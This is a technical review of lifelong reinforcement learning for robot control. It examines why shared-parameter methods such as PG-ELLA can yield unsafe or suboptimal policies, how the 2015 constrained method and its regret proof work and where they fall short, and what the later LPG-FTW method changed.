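# Unsafe and suboptimal control policies from lifelong learning methods, and why they arise

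## Lifelong learning of control policies, and what counts as unsafe or suboptimal

A control policy is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. For example, the autopilot of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, reads the drone's tilt and rotation and sets the speed of each rotor. Engineers can derive such a rule from a physical model, or they can let an agent find it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In lifelong reinforcement learning, one agent meets a sequence of tasks or conditions and reuses what it learned on earlier ones instead of starting each from random parameters. Much of the literature says "continual" instead of "lifelong". Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, observe that "lifelong" work has tended to stress quick adaptation and "continual" work has stressed not forgetting, but they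 treat the two as one field. This report uses the two terms interchangeably.

Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015) wrote in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* that existing lifelong learning methods had "limitations that can lead to suboptimal or unsafe control policies". By unsafe they meant capable of damaging the robot or its surroundings. Suboptimality and safety need different tests, but both are relative, so neither term means much unless the writer states what the policy is being compared with.

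### A robot arm and a coffee mug

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm at a table. The arm must turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, in that order, and then do all three again. A mug of coffee stands between the arm and its goal, and the arm should not tip it over.

The state $s$ is a list of 53 numbers: where the gripper is and where it was a moment ago, how far open it is, where the objects and the mug are, where the goal is. The action $a$ is four numbers, a movement along each of three axes and a command to the gripper. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and in practice it is a neural network whose weights are the policy's parameters. After every action the simulator returns a new state, drawn from a transition probability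 $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that the agent does not know, and a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that guides the arm through the steps of its present job. Together these parts make a Markov decision process. Its standard objective is the expected sum of rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r(s_i, a_i) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

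Training consists of trying actions, observing the rewards, and adjusting the weights to make better actions more probable. Two standard algorithms recur in the experiments. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from fresh experience, while SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from stored experience.

The simulator returns a second number as well. The cost $C(s,a)$ is the tilt of the mug in degrees, up to 90 when the mug lies on its side. Reward measures how well the task is going and cost measures safety violation, and everything that follows depends on keeping them apart. (Bou Ammar and colleagues wrote "cost" for what is really poor performance. That quantity is "loss" here.)

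A task is a particular pair of $p$ and $r$. A new job for the arm changes $r$, and usually $p$ too, since a drawer does not move like a faucet. Wear changes $p$ but not $r$. A loose joint moves differently in response to the same command. Coursey and colleagues study that case with simulated running robots that lose legs and get them back, switching every million steps. Their agents receive a signal at each change, or task boundary. A real joint loosens without any such signal, so results that rely on known boundaries apply to wear only if something else can detect the change.

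### Adding limits on cost

Nothing in $V_\pi$ mentions the mug. An arm that maximises it will swing straight through the coffee if that is the quickest way to the faucet. The usual repair is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_m$. In the form given in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the learner solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

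where $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward, averaged over starting states, and $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the same sum with cost $C_i$ in place of reward. The definition has hardly moved since; *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from practically the same one.

That covers a single task. Coursey and colleagues extend it to a sequence. While the agent trains on task $\tau$, with a set of earlier tasks behind it, it should solve

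$$\max_\pi V^{(\tau)}_\pi(s)$$

subject to

$$V^{(\kappa)}_\pi(s) \ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa,$$

$$V^{C_j,(\kappa)}_\pi(s) \le d^{(\kappa)}_j \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa, \text{ for } \tau \text{ itself, and for every cost } j.$$

Here $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy the agent had when it trained on task $\kappa$, and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of performance on old tasks. The agent must do as well as possible on the present task while staying within $\epsilon$ of its earlier performance on the old ones and breaking no cost limit on any task. The inequalities apply at every starting state, which is stricter than applying them to an average, where good starts can offset bad ones.

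Reward on old tasks may fall by up to $\epsilon$, but the old cost limits allow no violation. Meeting those limits doesn't show that the arm remembers a task, since an arm that has forgotten how to close the drawer could meet them by standing still. The reward and cost constraints may also conflict if $\pi^*_\kappa$ itself exceeded the cost limits. Suppose the arm first learned to close the drawer by knocking the mug aside, and this was the quickest way. Then there may be no policy that both stays within $\epsilon$ of that performance and keeps the mug upright, so failure to find one doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the learner.

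### Unsafe by which constraint

A cost limit can be soft or hard. A soft constraint holds on average, or enters only as a penalty that the learner trades against reward. A hard constraint must hold at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven versions, from the soft limit on expected total cost,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h} \gamma_c^h\, c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \xi,$$

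to the hard requirement that $c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi$ with probability 1 at every step $h$. Chance constraints lie in between, and cap the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode.

The same policy can be safe under one of these standards and unsafe under another. Suppose episodes last 500 steps, costs are not discounted, and the mug may be tilted for an average of five steps per episode. One policy knocks the mug flat at the start of one episode in a hundred and leaves it there for all 500 steps. A second policy brushes the mug in every episode, tilting it for five steps. Both average five tilted steps per episode, so both pass. Under a chance constraint that allows a tilted mug in at most 5% of episodes, the first policy passes, at 1%, and the second fails, at 100%. Under a hard constraint, which never allows the mug to tilt, both policies are unsafe.

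The probability of at least one bad step never exceeds the expected number of bad steps. Wachi and colleagues report that a standard workaround uses this inequality to enforce a chance constraint by limiting the expected number. A limit of 0.05 expected bad steps therefore guarantees the 5% chance constraint, but it also rules out the first policy, which already satisfied that constraint. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about robots, where the natural specification is often a probability, such as the probability of hitting an obstacle during a flight. They extended their training method to handle such limits directly and ran the resulting policies on a small drone and a humanoid.

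Most of the evidence concerns soft constraints. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most methods for constrained decision processes work with cumulative cost, and Coursey and colleagues chose soft constraints to study the trade-off between safety and adaptation. A method that looks safe in such an experiment has only kept the average cost low. That may be enough for a mug, but not for a rocket engine, which Coursey and colleagues give as an example of a system that needs hard limits.

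It also matters when the limit applies. *Some Insights into Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2020) argues that the ordinary objective considers only the policy that training eventually finds, not what any particular agent does along the way. This is harmless in a simulator. But a robot that keeps learning after deployment has no separate training phase in which its mistakes do no harm, so a lifelong method can end with a safe policy after weeks of unsafe behavior. Coursey and colleagues therefore add up cost over all of training.

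### Suboptimal by which reference

Policies are commonly called "suboptimal" relative to at least three baselines. The first is a controller trained from scratch on the same task with the same budget. Doing worse than this baseline is negative transfer, and surveys define a transfer score using the comparison. The second is a controller trained on all the tasks together rather than one at a time. The third is the best possible policy, which is unknown for large neural networks and so appears mostly in theory. Theoretical work often uses regret, the gap between the learner's accumulated loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Work on forgetting also compares the agent's score with its own earlier score.

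Whether a policy counts as suboptimal can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the arm closes the drawer in 70% of attempts at the end of its sequence. A controller trained from scratch manages 60%, one trained on all the tasks together manages 85%, and the arm itself managed 90% earlier in the sequence. The arm then does better than it would have without lifelong learning, but it falls short of what the data allowed and has lost some of its earlier skill. Someone who reports only one comparison can choose which of these conclusions to support.

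The reference policy used to judge suboptimality must operate under the same limits as the policy being judged. Coursey and colleagues tested controllers on a running robot with a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. Plain PPO earned an average reward of 2,079 at a total cost of 7,368, while their cost-penalised method earned 1,631 at a cost of 393. The roughly one-fifth difference in reward is not a fair measure of the second controller's suboptimality, because the reward is mostly for forward speed and PPO earned a good part of it by exceeding the limit. The second controller should be compared with the best policy that obeys the limit, which earns less than the best policy without one.

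### Safe and useless, effective and unsafe

The coffee mug task shows how differently a policy can score on the two standards. Plain PPO completed 89% of its tasks, at an average total cost of about 112,000. CPPO-PID, a variant that uses feedback to adjust the weight on cost as the measured cost moves away from its limit, reduced the cost to about 18,000 but completed only 1% of its tasks. An arm that does very little rarely spills coffee. Constrained policy optimisation, the algorithm from the 2017 paper, had an 85% success rate and a cost of about 69,000, so lowering the cost does not always reduce success as much.

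The cost figures are rough. Coursey and colleagues ran five random seeds per method, and the standard deviation of PPO's cost, pooled over seeds and tasks, is about 246,000, more than twice the mean. The order of the methods in the middle of the table could easily change with more runs. The gap in success between 0.89 and 0.01 is unlikely to reverse, since the standard deviations are 0.17 and 0.02. The cost of 18,000 is lower than the others, but it is a total over training, so it doesn't show whether the final policy met its limit.

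An agent can even incur a low cost by accident. On the running robot, an agent that mixed stored experience into PPO's updates had no safety mechanism, yet its cost was only 667, less than a tenth of PPO's. Its reward was 505, about a quarter of PPO's. Coursey and colleagues attribute the low cost to slow learning, because the limit was on speed and this robot had barely learned to run. Cost and reward figures are each nearly impossible to interpret without the other.

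Most of the field reports performance but not safety. Pan and colleagues compare the metrics used in seven benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning. These metrics include average performance, forgetting, transfer and sample efficiency, but no benchmark includes a safety cost. So there is far more evidence about suboptimal lifelong policies than about unsafe ones.

### What the methods optimise

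Surveys classify lifelong learning methods differently. Pan and colleagues sort them by the kind of knowledge they store, *LibContinual* (2025) uses five families, and *ARROW* (2026) uses three. Sorting them by what training optimises is the most helpful for tracing failures.

| Family | How earlier learning carries over | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training continues from the old weights, with nothing to protect them | Reward on the present task |
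| Shared parameter basis | Each task's parameters are a mix of common components, $\theta_k = L s_k$ | Average loss over the tasks seen so far |
| Penalty on parameter change | Weights that mattered for old tasks resist change, as in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Present reward, minus a charge for moving those weights |
| Replay | Stored or regenerated old experience goes into each update | Approximately, performance on all tasks together |
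| Distillation | One network learns to reproduce the outputs of earlier policies | Agreement with those policies, usually alongside present reward |
| Network expansion | New weights join the network and the old ones stay as they were | Present reward, through the new weights |

The families also have different requirements. *ARROW* notes that EWC and modular networks require task boundaries or labels. Some replay methods do not, but replay requires memory, and Coursey and colleagues' replay agent ran out of memory on two of their three benchmarks. The parameter count of progressive neural networks, an early form of expansion, grows with the square of the number of tasks.

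The right-hand column contains no cost for the standard form of any of the six families. A designer can add one by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward, or by imposing constraints on each task, as Bou Ammar and colleagues did. The standard methods can still help with safety, because a method that preserves an old policy preserves its safe behavior, but it preserves unsafe behavior equally well. If the old policy's path to the faucet went through the mug, distillation will train the new network to take the same path and will count that as success.

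### Six ways to fail

Failures of lifelong policies have six main causes, and any one controller may suffer from several.

- Sharing parameters without constraints: the learner adjusts common components to lower the average loss, and nothing keeps the resulting policy for any single task inside that task's limits.
- Negative transfer: what the agent learned earlier leaves it worse at a new task than a learner that starts from scratch.
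- Loss of plasticity: after long training the network can no longer learn well, whatever the next task happens to be.
- Forgetting of safe behaviour: training on a later task overwrites the habits that kept cost within its limit on an earlier one.
- Forgetting of hazards: a policy that successfully avoids a danger stops gathering experience of it, and its estimate of the danger decays.
- Violations during adaptation: conditions change, and the policy runs up cost in the interval before it has adjusted.

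## Sharing policy parameters between tasks without safety constraints

When Bou Ammar and colleagues warned of suboptimal and unsafe policies in 2015, they were criticising two methods that were partly their own. *ELLA* (Ruvolo and Eaton, 2013) introduced the Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithm for prediction problems, such as finding land mines in radar images. *Online Multi-Task Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues, 2014) adapted it to control as PG-ELLA. "PG" stands for policy gradient, a method in which the agent estimates how its expected reward changes with each parameter of the policy and adjusts the parameters to increase it.

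The 2015 paper criticised these methods for depending too heavily on a good starting policy, for regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and for optimising shared knowledge without constraints. Only the third criticism concerns safety, and it is also the best founded, although the paper's experiments do little to support it.

### A shared basis

Both methods assume that the policies for related tasks have parts in common. If a policy has $d$ parameters, the parts are the $k$ columns of a $d \times k$ matrix $L$, called the basis. Task $t$ combines them using its own $k$ coefficients $s_t$:

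$$\alpha_t = L s_t.$$

With 100 parameters and five columns, five numbers are enough to specify the policy for a new task.

PG-ELLA doesn't search for those five numbers directly. It first trains an ordinary policy on the new task alone, which gives parameters $\alpha_t^*$. It then picks coefficients that bring $L s_t$ close to $\alpha_t^*$, and finally adjusts $L$ so that the fit is good on average over the $T$ tasks so far. The quantity it minimises is

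$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{s_t}\Big[(\alpha_t^* - L s_t)^\top \Gamma_t\, (\alpha_t^* - L s_t) + \mu \lVert s_t\rVert_1\Big] + \lambda \lVert L\rVert_F^2.$$

The $\mu$ term favours policies that use few columns, and the $\lambda$ term keeps the entries of $L$ small. The matrix $\Gamma_t$ describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from $\alpha_t^*$ in each direction.

That quadratic form comes from a second-order Taylor expansion around $\alpha_t^*$. The true loss on an old task depends on every trajectory the robot recorded there, so recomputing it for all tasks at every update would take longer as tasks accumulate. Near $\alpha_t^*$, the loss is approximately a constant plus a slope term plus a curvature term. The constant doesn't affect where the minimum lies, and the slope at an optimum is zero, so only the curvature term remains. PG-ELLA can therefore discard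 the trajectories and keep only $\alpha_t^*$ and the curvature there for each task.

To save more computation, it recomputes $s_t$ only while the robot is training on task $t$. But $L$ keeps changing afterwards, so the policies for earlier tasks change too.

Suppose two tasks have two policy parameters each, with optimal values $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the loss is the squared distance from the optimum. A basis with two columns can reproduce both policies exactly, but a basis with one column restricts both to a single line through the origin. The best line runs in the direction $(3, 1)$, halfway between the two optima, and its nearest point to either optimum is $(0.9, 0.3)$. Both tasks therefore get the same policy, and each has a loss of $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.1$. Training each task separately would give a loss of zero.

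Real tasks come with limited data, and in that case the compromise can help. On four data sets, Ruvolo and Eaton compared ELLA with a slower method that trains on all tasks together. Separately trained models reached between 92.9% and 98.0% of the joint method's accuracy. ELLA reached between 97.7% and 99.7% and learned at least 1,350 times faster than the joint method. PG-ELLA also did well on simulated pendulums, springs and 15 versions of a quadrotor. However, the 2014 experiments used $L s_t$ as a starting point and then continued ordinary training on each task, so they show that the compromise is a good starting point but not that it is a good policy to run without further training.

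### Dependence on the starting policy

The quality of the Taylor expansion depends on the point around which it is taken. Policy gradient methods find a local optimum at best, and the one they find depends on where they start. Bou Ammar and colleagues argued that PG-ELLA therefore needs initial policies that already produce near-optimal trajectories.

The details of PG-ELLA support them. It draws its first trajectories on a new task from a random policy, and at each visit it makes a single pass over the data instead of training to convergence. So $\alpha_t^*$ is often not even a local optimum, and the slope term that the expansion drops is not zero. Suppose training on the first task in the example stops at $(0.4, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The stored bowl is then centred at $(0.4, 0)$, and until the robot revisits the task, every update of $L$ is computed as if that half-trained policy were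 the best one available.

ELLA is less prone to this problem. For linear models with squared loss, its expansion of the loss is exact, and an ordinary solver finds the single-task optimum from any starting point. The criticism applies mainly to using the same expansion in reinforcement learning, where the loss has many local minima.

The quadrotor experiments from 2014 and 2015 both started from a linear quadratic regulator, a controller that engineers compute from a model of the drone. The 2015 experiments used it for the new method as well as the old ones. Neither set of experiments compared good starting policies with bad ones, so the claim that the 2015 method depends less on its initialisation is supported only by argument.

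### Regret that grows with every round

In round $j$ a task $t_j$ arrives, and the learner holds a vector $\theta_j$ that contains the whole basis and the coefficients for every task. After $R$ rounds its regret, the gap to the best fixed choice in hindsight, is

$$\mathfrak{R}_R = \sum_{j=1}^{R} l_{t_j}(\theta_j) - \inf_{u \in \mathcal{K}} \sum_{j=1}^{R} l_{t_j}(u),$$

where $l_t$ is the loss on task $t$ and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of allowed choices. The growth rate matters more than the size. A learner that does worse than the best fixed choice by 0.1 in every round has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, and it never catches up. If regret grows as $\sqrt{R}$ instead, with a constant of 1, it is only 100 after 10,000 rounds. The average gap is then 0.01 per round and still shrinking.

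A policy with low regret can still be suboptimal. Regret compares the learner with the best single basis and set of coefficients, so it doesn't measure the performance lost by sharing a basis. In the two-task example, a learner that used $(0.9, 0.3)$ for both tasks in every round would have zero regret, because no other single direction does better.

Bou Ammar and colleagues wrote, without proof, that ELLA and PG-ELLA have regret of order $\mathcal{O}(R)$ because their objectives average the loss over all tasks. But $\mathcal{O}(R)$ is only an upper bound, and any method with bounded losses satisfies it. They needed a lower bound showing that regret grows in proportion to $R$. Averaging is also an unlikely cause, because dividing a sum by $T$ doesn't move its minimum, except by changing how much the sum weighs against the penalty terms. Ruvolo and Eaton had called the same averaging "crucial"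 to their convergence guarantees.

Those guarantees are the natural thing to compare with the charge. Ruvolo and Eaton assumed that tasks come independently from one fixed distribution, and that each task has a unique best set of coefficients. They then proved three results:

- The change in $L$ from one task to the next shrinks as $1/T$. (By itself this doesn't show that $L$ settles down, because steps of size $1/T$ can add up without limit.)
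- Freezing old coefficients costs nothing in the long run: the average loss with frozen coefficients and the average loss with every coefficient recomputed converge to the same value.
- $L$ approaches the stationary points of the expected loss on a random new task, which are the points where the slope is zero.

If the stationary point that $L$ approaches is the global minimum, the gap per task goes to zero and regret grows more slowly than $T$, provided the loss includes the penalties. This would contradict the criticism that regret is linear. If the stationary point is only a local minimum, a gap remains on every task and regret is linear. The objective isn't convex in $L$ and $s$ together, and Ruvolo and Eaton did not prove that ELLA converges to the global minimum.

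There is a better argument that ELLA has linear regret than the one in the 2015 paper. ELLA's penalty $\lambda \lVert L \rVert_F^2$ has a fixed weight relative to the average loss, so it keeps $L$ smaller than is optimal no matter how much data arrives. If regret counts only the losses, this adds a little regret on every task, and the total grows linearly. In the 2015 algorithm, the penalty's relative weight falls as $1/\sqrt{R}$. But a designer could get a similar effect in ELLA by reducing $\lambda$ over time, so the flaw is in how $\lambda$ is set rather than in the idea of a shared basis.

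### Safe alone, unsafe when shared

Policies can be unsafe simply because the optimisation problem omits the safety limits. Suppose that in the two-task example, safety on the first task requires its second parameter to be at most 0.2. The optimum $(1, 0)$ meets this limit, but the shared policy $(0.9, 0.3)$ violates it, even though it minimises the average loss.

The order of events makes it worse. Leave out the small penalty terms and run the PG-ELLA update on the two tasks in sequence. After the first task the basis is $(1, 0)$ and the coefficient is 1, so the policy is $(1, 0)$ and passes any inspection. The second task has its optimum at $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the nearest multiple of the present basis has coefficient 0.8. With both coefficients frozen, the update picks the $L$ that minimises

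$$\lVert (1,0) - L \rVert^2 + \lVert (0.8, 0.6) - 0.8 L \rVert^2,$$

which is about $(1, 0.29)$. The first task's policy is now $(1, 0.29)$ as well, which exceeds its limit, although the robot hasn't touched that task since the inspection.

Ruvolo and Eaton call this kind of improvement "reverse transfer" and found it in all four of their data sets, mostly on tasks learned early. This benefit comes from the same update that moved the first policy out of its safe region. If an engineer certifies a policy at the end of its training, learning the next task may still change the policy's parameters.

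Bou Ammar and colleagues also said that unconstrained sharing can lead to "unbounded" policies. This claim is wrong for ELLA under its own assumptions, because Ruvolo and Eaton prove that the penalties keep every entry of $L$ and $s_t$ below a constant. The claim is more plausible for control. In *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, Mendez, Wang and Eaton (2020) point out that with REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, the estimated curvature can have the wrong sign in some directions. The bowl opens downwards in those directions, and the update may move the policy arbitrarily far. The objection to unconstrained sharing holds either way, because bounded parameters can also be unsafe, as the example shows.

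One crude fix is to keep the shared direction and scale the first policy back until it meets its limit. This gives $(0.6, 0.2)$ and doubles the loss to $0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.2$.

### Writing the limits into the problem

The remedy of 2015 is to make the limits part of the optimisation. Each task comes with a matrix $A_t$ and a vector $b_t$, and its parameters must satisfy $A_t \alpha_t \le b_t$. Each row is one linear limit. In the example the row is $(0, 1)$ and the bound is 0.2. After $r$ rounds the learner should solve

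$$\min_{L, S}\ \sum_{j=1}^{r} \eta\, l_{t_j}(L s_{t_j}) + \mu_1 \lVert S \rVert_F^2 + \mu_2 \lVert L \rVert_F^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad A_t L s_t \le b_t \ \text{for every task seen so far}, \qquad pI \preceq L^\top L \preceq qI,$$

where $S$ collects the coefficients of all tasks, $\eta$ is a weight on the losses, and $p$ and $q$ are positive numbers. The upper bound $q$ stops the basis from growing without limit. The lower bound $p$ stops its columns from shrinking to nothing or turning into copies of one another, in which case they would carry no useful knowledge.

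Each round then has three steps.

1. The learner collects trajectories on the task that has arrived.
2. It ignores the limits and improves the policy by alternating between two updates, changing $L$ with $S$ fixed and then $S$ with $L$ fixed. The result may be unsafe.
3. It projects that result onto the allowed set, which means finding the nearest $L$ and $S$ that satisfy all the limits. This step alternates as well. A semidefinite program (a convex optimisation over matrices) updates $L$, and a second-order cone program (a convex optimisation over vectors) updates $S$.

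The remedy can in principle do better than scaling back because it can change $L$ as well as the coefficients. Solving the two-task example with the safety limit in force tilts the shared line towards the first task's optimum. The first task gets about $(0.91, 0.20)$ at a loss of 0.05, and the second gets about $(0.89, 0.19)$ at a loss of 0.17. The total is 0.22, compared with 0.30 for scaling back. Most of the loss now falls on the second task, which had no safety limit, because a constraint on one task also affects the tasks that share its parameters.

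Sometimes no shared basis of the chosen size is safe. Suppose the first task requires a first parameter of at least 0.8 and a second of at most 0.2, while the second task requires a first parameter between 0 and 1 and a second of at least 0.5. A one-column basis puts both tasks' parameters on the same line through the origin, but the first task needs a slope of at most 0.25 and the second needs at least 0.5. Adding a second column solves the problem, but the algorithm takes the number of columns as given, and the proof assumes that a safe basis of that size exists.

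The bounds on the basis above correct those in the 2015 paper, which first prints the lower bound as $\lambda_{\min}(LL^\top) \ge p$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. This can't hold when $L$ has fewer columns than rows, as a compact basis does. For example, if $L$ is the single column $(3, 1)/\sqrt{10}$, then $LL^\top$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and the smallest stays 0 however $L$ is scaled. The derivation later switches to $L^\top L$, which equals 1 in this example and avoids this problem. The paper justifies the switch by saying that the two matrices have the same spectrum, but this is true only of their nonzero eigenvalues. It then prints $p$ and $q$ the wrong way round.

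Those slips are easy to repair, but a sign error in the projection step is more awkward. The squared distance between a new basis $L$ and the unconstrained one $\tilde L$ contains the term $-2\,\mathrm{trace}(\tilde L^\top L)$, which favors staying close to $\tilde L$. The printed objective has a plus sign there. After the next simplification, the program for $L$ finds the smallest basis that the constraints allow, regardless of $\tilde L$. The software may well be correct, but anyone who implements the method from the printed formulas would not get a projection.

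### Why the bound is proportional to √R

The proof follows a standard pattern from online learning. It starts by replacing the loss in each round with its tangent at the present constrained solution $\hat\theta_j$. Write $\hat f_j$ for the vector that describes the tangent. One round moves the solution by at most $\eta \lVert \hat f_j \rVert$, so a small $\eta$ means a cautious learner. Adding up the rounds gives, for any allowed fixed choice $u$,

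$$\sum_{j=1}^{R} \big(l_{t_j}(\hat\theta_j) - l_{t_j}(u)\big) \le \eta \sum_{j=1}^{R} \lVert \hat f_j \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\eta}\big(\Omega_0(u) - \Omega_0(\hat\theta_1)\big),$$

where $\Omega_0$ is the penalty on the size of $L$ and $S$. The first term on the right is the price of reacting too strongly to each round, and the second is the price of reacting too slowly.

The safety limits help bound both terms. They confine each task's parameters to a region of known size, and the bounds $p$ and $q$ do the same for the basis, so the tangents and the penalty are also bounded. If $\lVert \hat f_j \rVert^2 \le G$ and the penalty difference is at most $D$, the regret is at most $\eta R G + D/\eta$. This bound grows linearly in $R$ if $\eta$ is $1$ or $1/R$, but setting $\eta = 1/\sqrt{R}$ gives $(G + D)\sqrt{R}$. The designer has to know $R$ in advance to set $\eta$, which is an odd requirement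 for a lifelong learner. A common way to avoid it is to restart with a longer horizon each time the old one runs out.

The argument's weak point is its use of tangents to the loss. If the loss were convex in $\theta$, its tangent would lie below it everywhere, and a bound on the regret for the tangents would also bound the true regret. But the policy depends on the product $L s$, which isn't convex in $L$ and $s$ together. For example, suppose the policy has one parameter, with its optimum at 1, and the loss is $(1 - Ls)^2$. The choices $L = 2, s = 0.5$ and $L = 0.5, s = 2$ both have zero loss. Halfway between them, at $L = s = 1.25$, the product is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.32. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

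The safe set isn't convex either, though the standard argument about projections requires it to be. With the same numbers and the safety constraint $Ls \le 1.2$, both endpoints are safe but the midpoint isn't. Bou Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is convex only in $L$ and $S$ separately. They also say that linear losses around a single point are too restrictive, so they take a new tangent in every round. This improves the algorithm but doesn't fix the gap in the proof, which establishes a $\sqrt{R}$ bound only for linearised losses.

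The printed derivation also drops the term for how well each trajectory went, treating it as an additive constant. This leaves a loss equal to the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, which a policy can make low by repeating whatever the robot did, successful or not. The theorem is about this printed loss, although the learning algorithm in the experiments does account for how well trajectories went, so this is probably an omission in the write-up.

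Finally, the constant in front of $\sqrt{R}$ is proportional to the number of distinct tasks. The bound stays sublinear if the robot keeps returning to the same ten tasks. If every round brings a new task, the number of tasks equals $R$ and the bound grows as $R^{1.5}$, which is worse than the linear growth the method is supposed to avoid. ELLA's results do cover an endless supply of new tasks, provided they come from one fixed distribution. The 2015 theorem, however, has the advantage of allowing tasks to come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. Later proofs of sublinear regret, such as those in *Distributed Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sub-Linear Regret*, by El-Zini, Tutunov and colleagues, and in *Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Representation*, are for different algorithms.

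### One observation against 545

Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems: a mass on a damped spring, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor that has to stay stable. They made ten tasks from each by varying physical properties such as mass or inertia. Training ranged from 150 rounds on the spring to 10,000 on the quadrotor. In each round, the learner observed one task through 50 trajectories of 150 steps each. They compared the method with PG-ELLA and with a standard policy gradient method that shares nothing between tasks.

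On tasks without safety limits the new method learned faster than both, even though the standard method received 50 extra trajectories per iteration. For tasks with limits, the researchers marked out a safe region of parameter space in advance and counted how many observations of a task each method needed before its parameters lay inside. Their conference slides give the averages:

| System | 2015 method | PG-ELLA | Standard policy gradient |
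|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and mass | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| Cart and pole | 1 | 309 | 320 |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 510 | 545 |

An observation is 7,500 time steps, so the standard method took about four million steps to bring the quadrotor's parameters into the safe region. The large difference between the methods is mostly because only the 2015 method receives the safe region as an input and projects onto it. Standard policy gradient with the same projection added would presumably also need one observation, but that comparison is missing. Without it, we can't tell whether combining parameter sharing with safety constraints works any better than using the constraints alone.

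Of the two unconstrained methods, PG-ELLA reached the safe region slightly sooner on all three systems than the one that shares no parameters. If sharing parameters made policies unsafe, PG-ELLA should have taken longer. Both methods eventually reached the safe region, whereas the shared policy in the two-task example stays outside its limit permanently. The test design probably explains the difference. In the constrained runs on the spring and the cart-pole, the learner saw the same task in every round, and the researchers describe the quadrotor test as similar. With only one task arriving, no second task can pull the basis away from the first one's safe region. The experiment shows that a method without safety constraints can violate them, but not that interference between tasks is the cause.

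The performance curves in the 2015 paper come from unconstrained tasks, so the paper doesn't report how much the safety limits reduce reward. In the two-task example, the reduction ranged from twice the original loss on one task to a large loss on the other.

In these tests, "safe" meant that the policy's parameters stayed within limits, but the physical quantities people care about are states, such as where the mass goes and how far the drone tilts. Bou Ammar and colleagues say that the formulation supports limits on joint torque, acceleration and position. This is plausible for torque, because when a policy's average action is a weighted sum of sensor readings, small weights mean small actions. It is less certain for position, which also depends on the system's dynamics.

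In the 2014 experiments, the masses on the spring ranged from 0.5 to 5 kilograms. If the parameters bring the lightest mass to its target as fast as possible without overshooting, the heaviest mass, with the same spring and damper, overshoots by 35% of its starting distance. Released one metre away, it swings 35 centimetres past the target, so it would hit a wall 20 centimetres behind the target. The same parameters would then be safe for one task and unsafe for the other. The method allows a separate region of parameter space for each task, but an engineer has to know the mass and work out its motion to choose the right region, and learning is often meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. The published results don't show whether any simulated mass, pole or drone went somewhere it shouldn't have.

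According to a poster for the 2015 work, the method also keeps policies in the safe region during the search. This matters for a robot that learns while it operates, and PG-ELLA has no similar property. But the count in the table is one observation, so the robot still has to produce its first 50 trajectories with whatever policy it starts from.

### What later factored methods changed

Mendez, Wang and Eaton kept the shared basis but changed how the agent uses it. On a new task, their method, LPG-FTW (for "lifelong policy gradient: faster training without forgetting"), holds $L$ fixed and searches directly for the best coefficients $s_t$, instead of training a separate policy and then compressing it. Each policy it tries is therefore a combination of the shared columns. After training on the task, it updates $L$. They also put the slope term back into the Taylor expansion, since the best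 policy within the basis is usually not the best policy overall. They build the first $k$ columns one at a time, so that each early task adds only what the earlier columns lack.

Mendez and colleagues made the direct measurement that was missing in 2015, at least for performance. They trained simulated running and hopping robots on six sets of 20 or 50 tasks, with varying gravity or body proportions. They scored each policy after training on its task, again after the update of $L$, and once more after the whole sequence. PG-ELLA's performance fell at the update, when only the shared parameters had changed. By the end of the sequence it had forgotten earlier tasks in all six sets, and it did worse than separate training throughout. LPG-FTW lost no performance at the update or afterwards in these sets.

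This is good evidence that compressing separately trained policies into a common basis can damage them, though it comes from one research group comparing its new method with its old one over five random task orders. The agent also encountered each task only once, whereas in PG-ELLA's original tests it returned to each task many times.

On Meta-World, a harder benchmark in which a simulated robot arm manipulates various objects, LPG-FTW again learned faster than its competitors. It forgot a little over a sequence of 10 tasks and nothing over a sequence of 48, which the researchers attribute to the basis having been trained on enough tasks to converge. They acknowledge that because the search is restricted to the shared basis, it may miss better policies outside it. Their convergence proofs still assume that tasks come from a fixed distribution, and the agent has to be told which task it is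 facing to pick the right coefficients.

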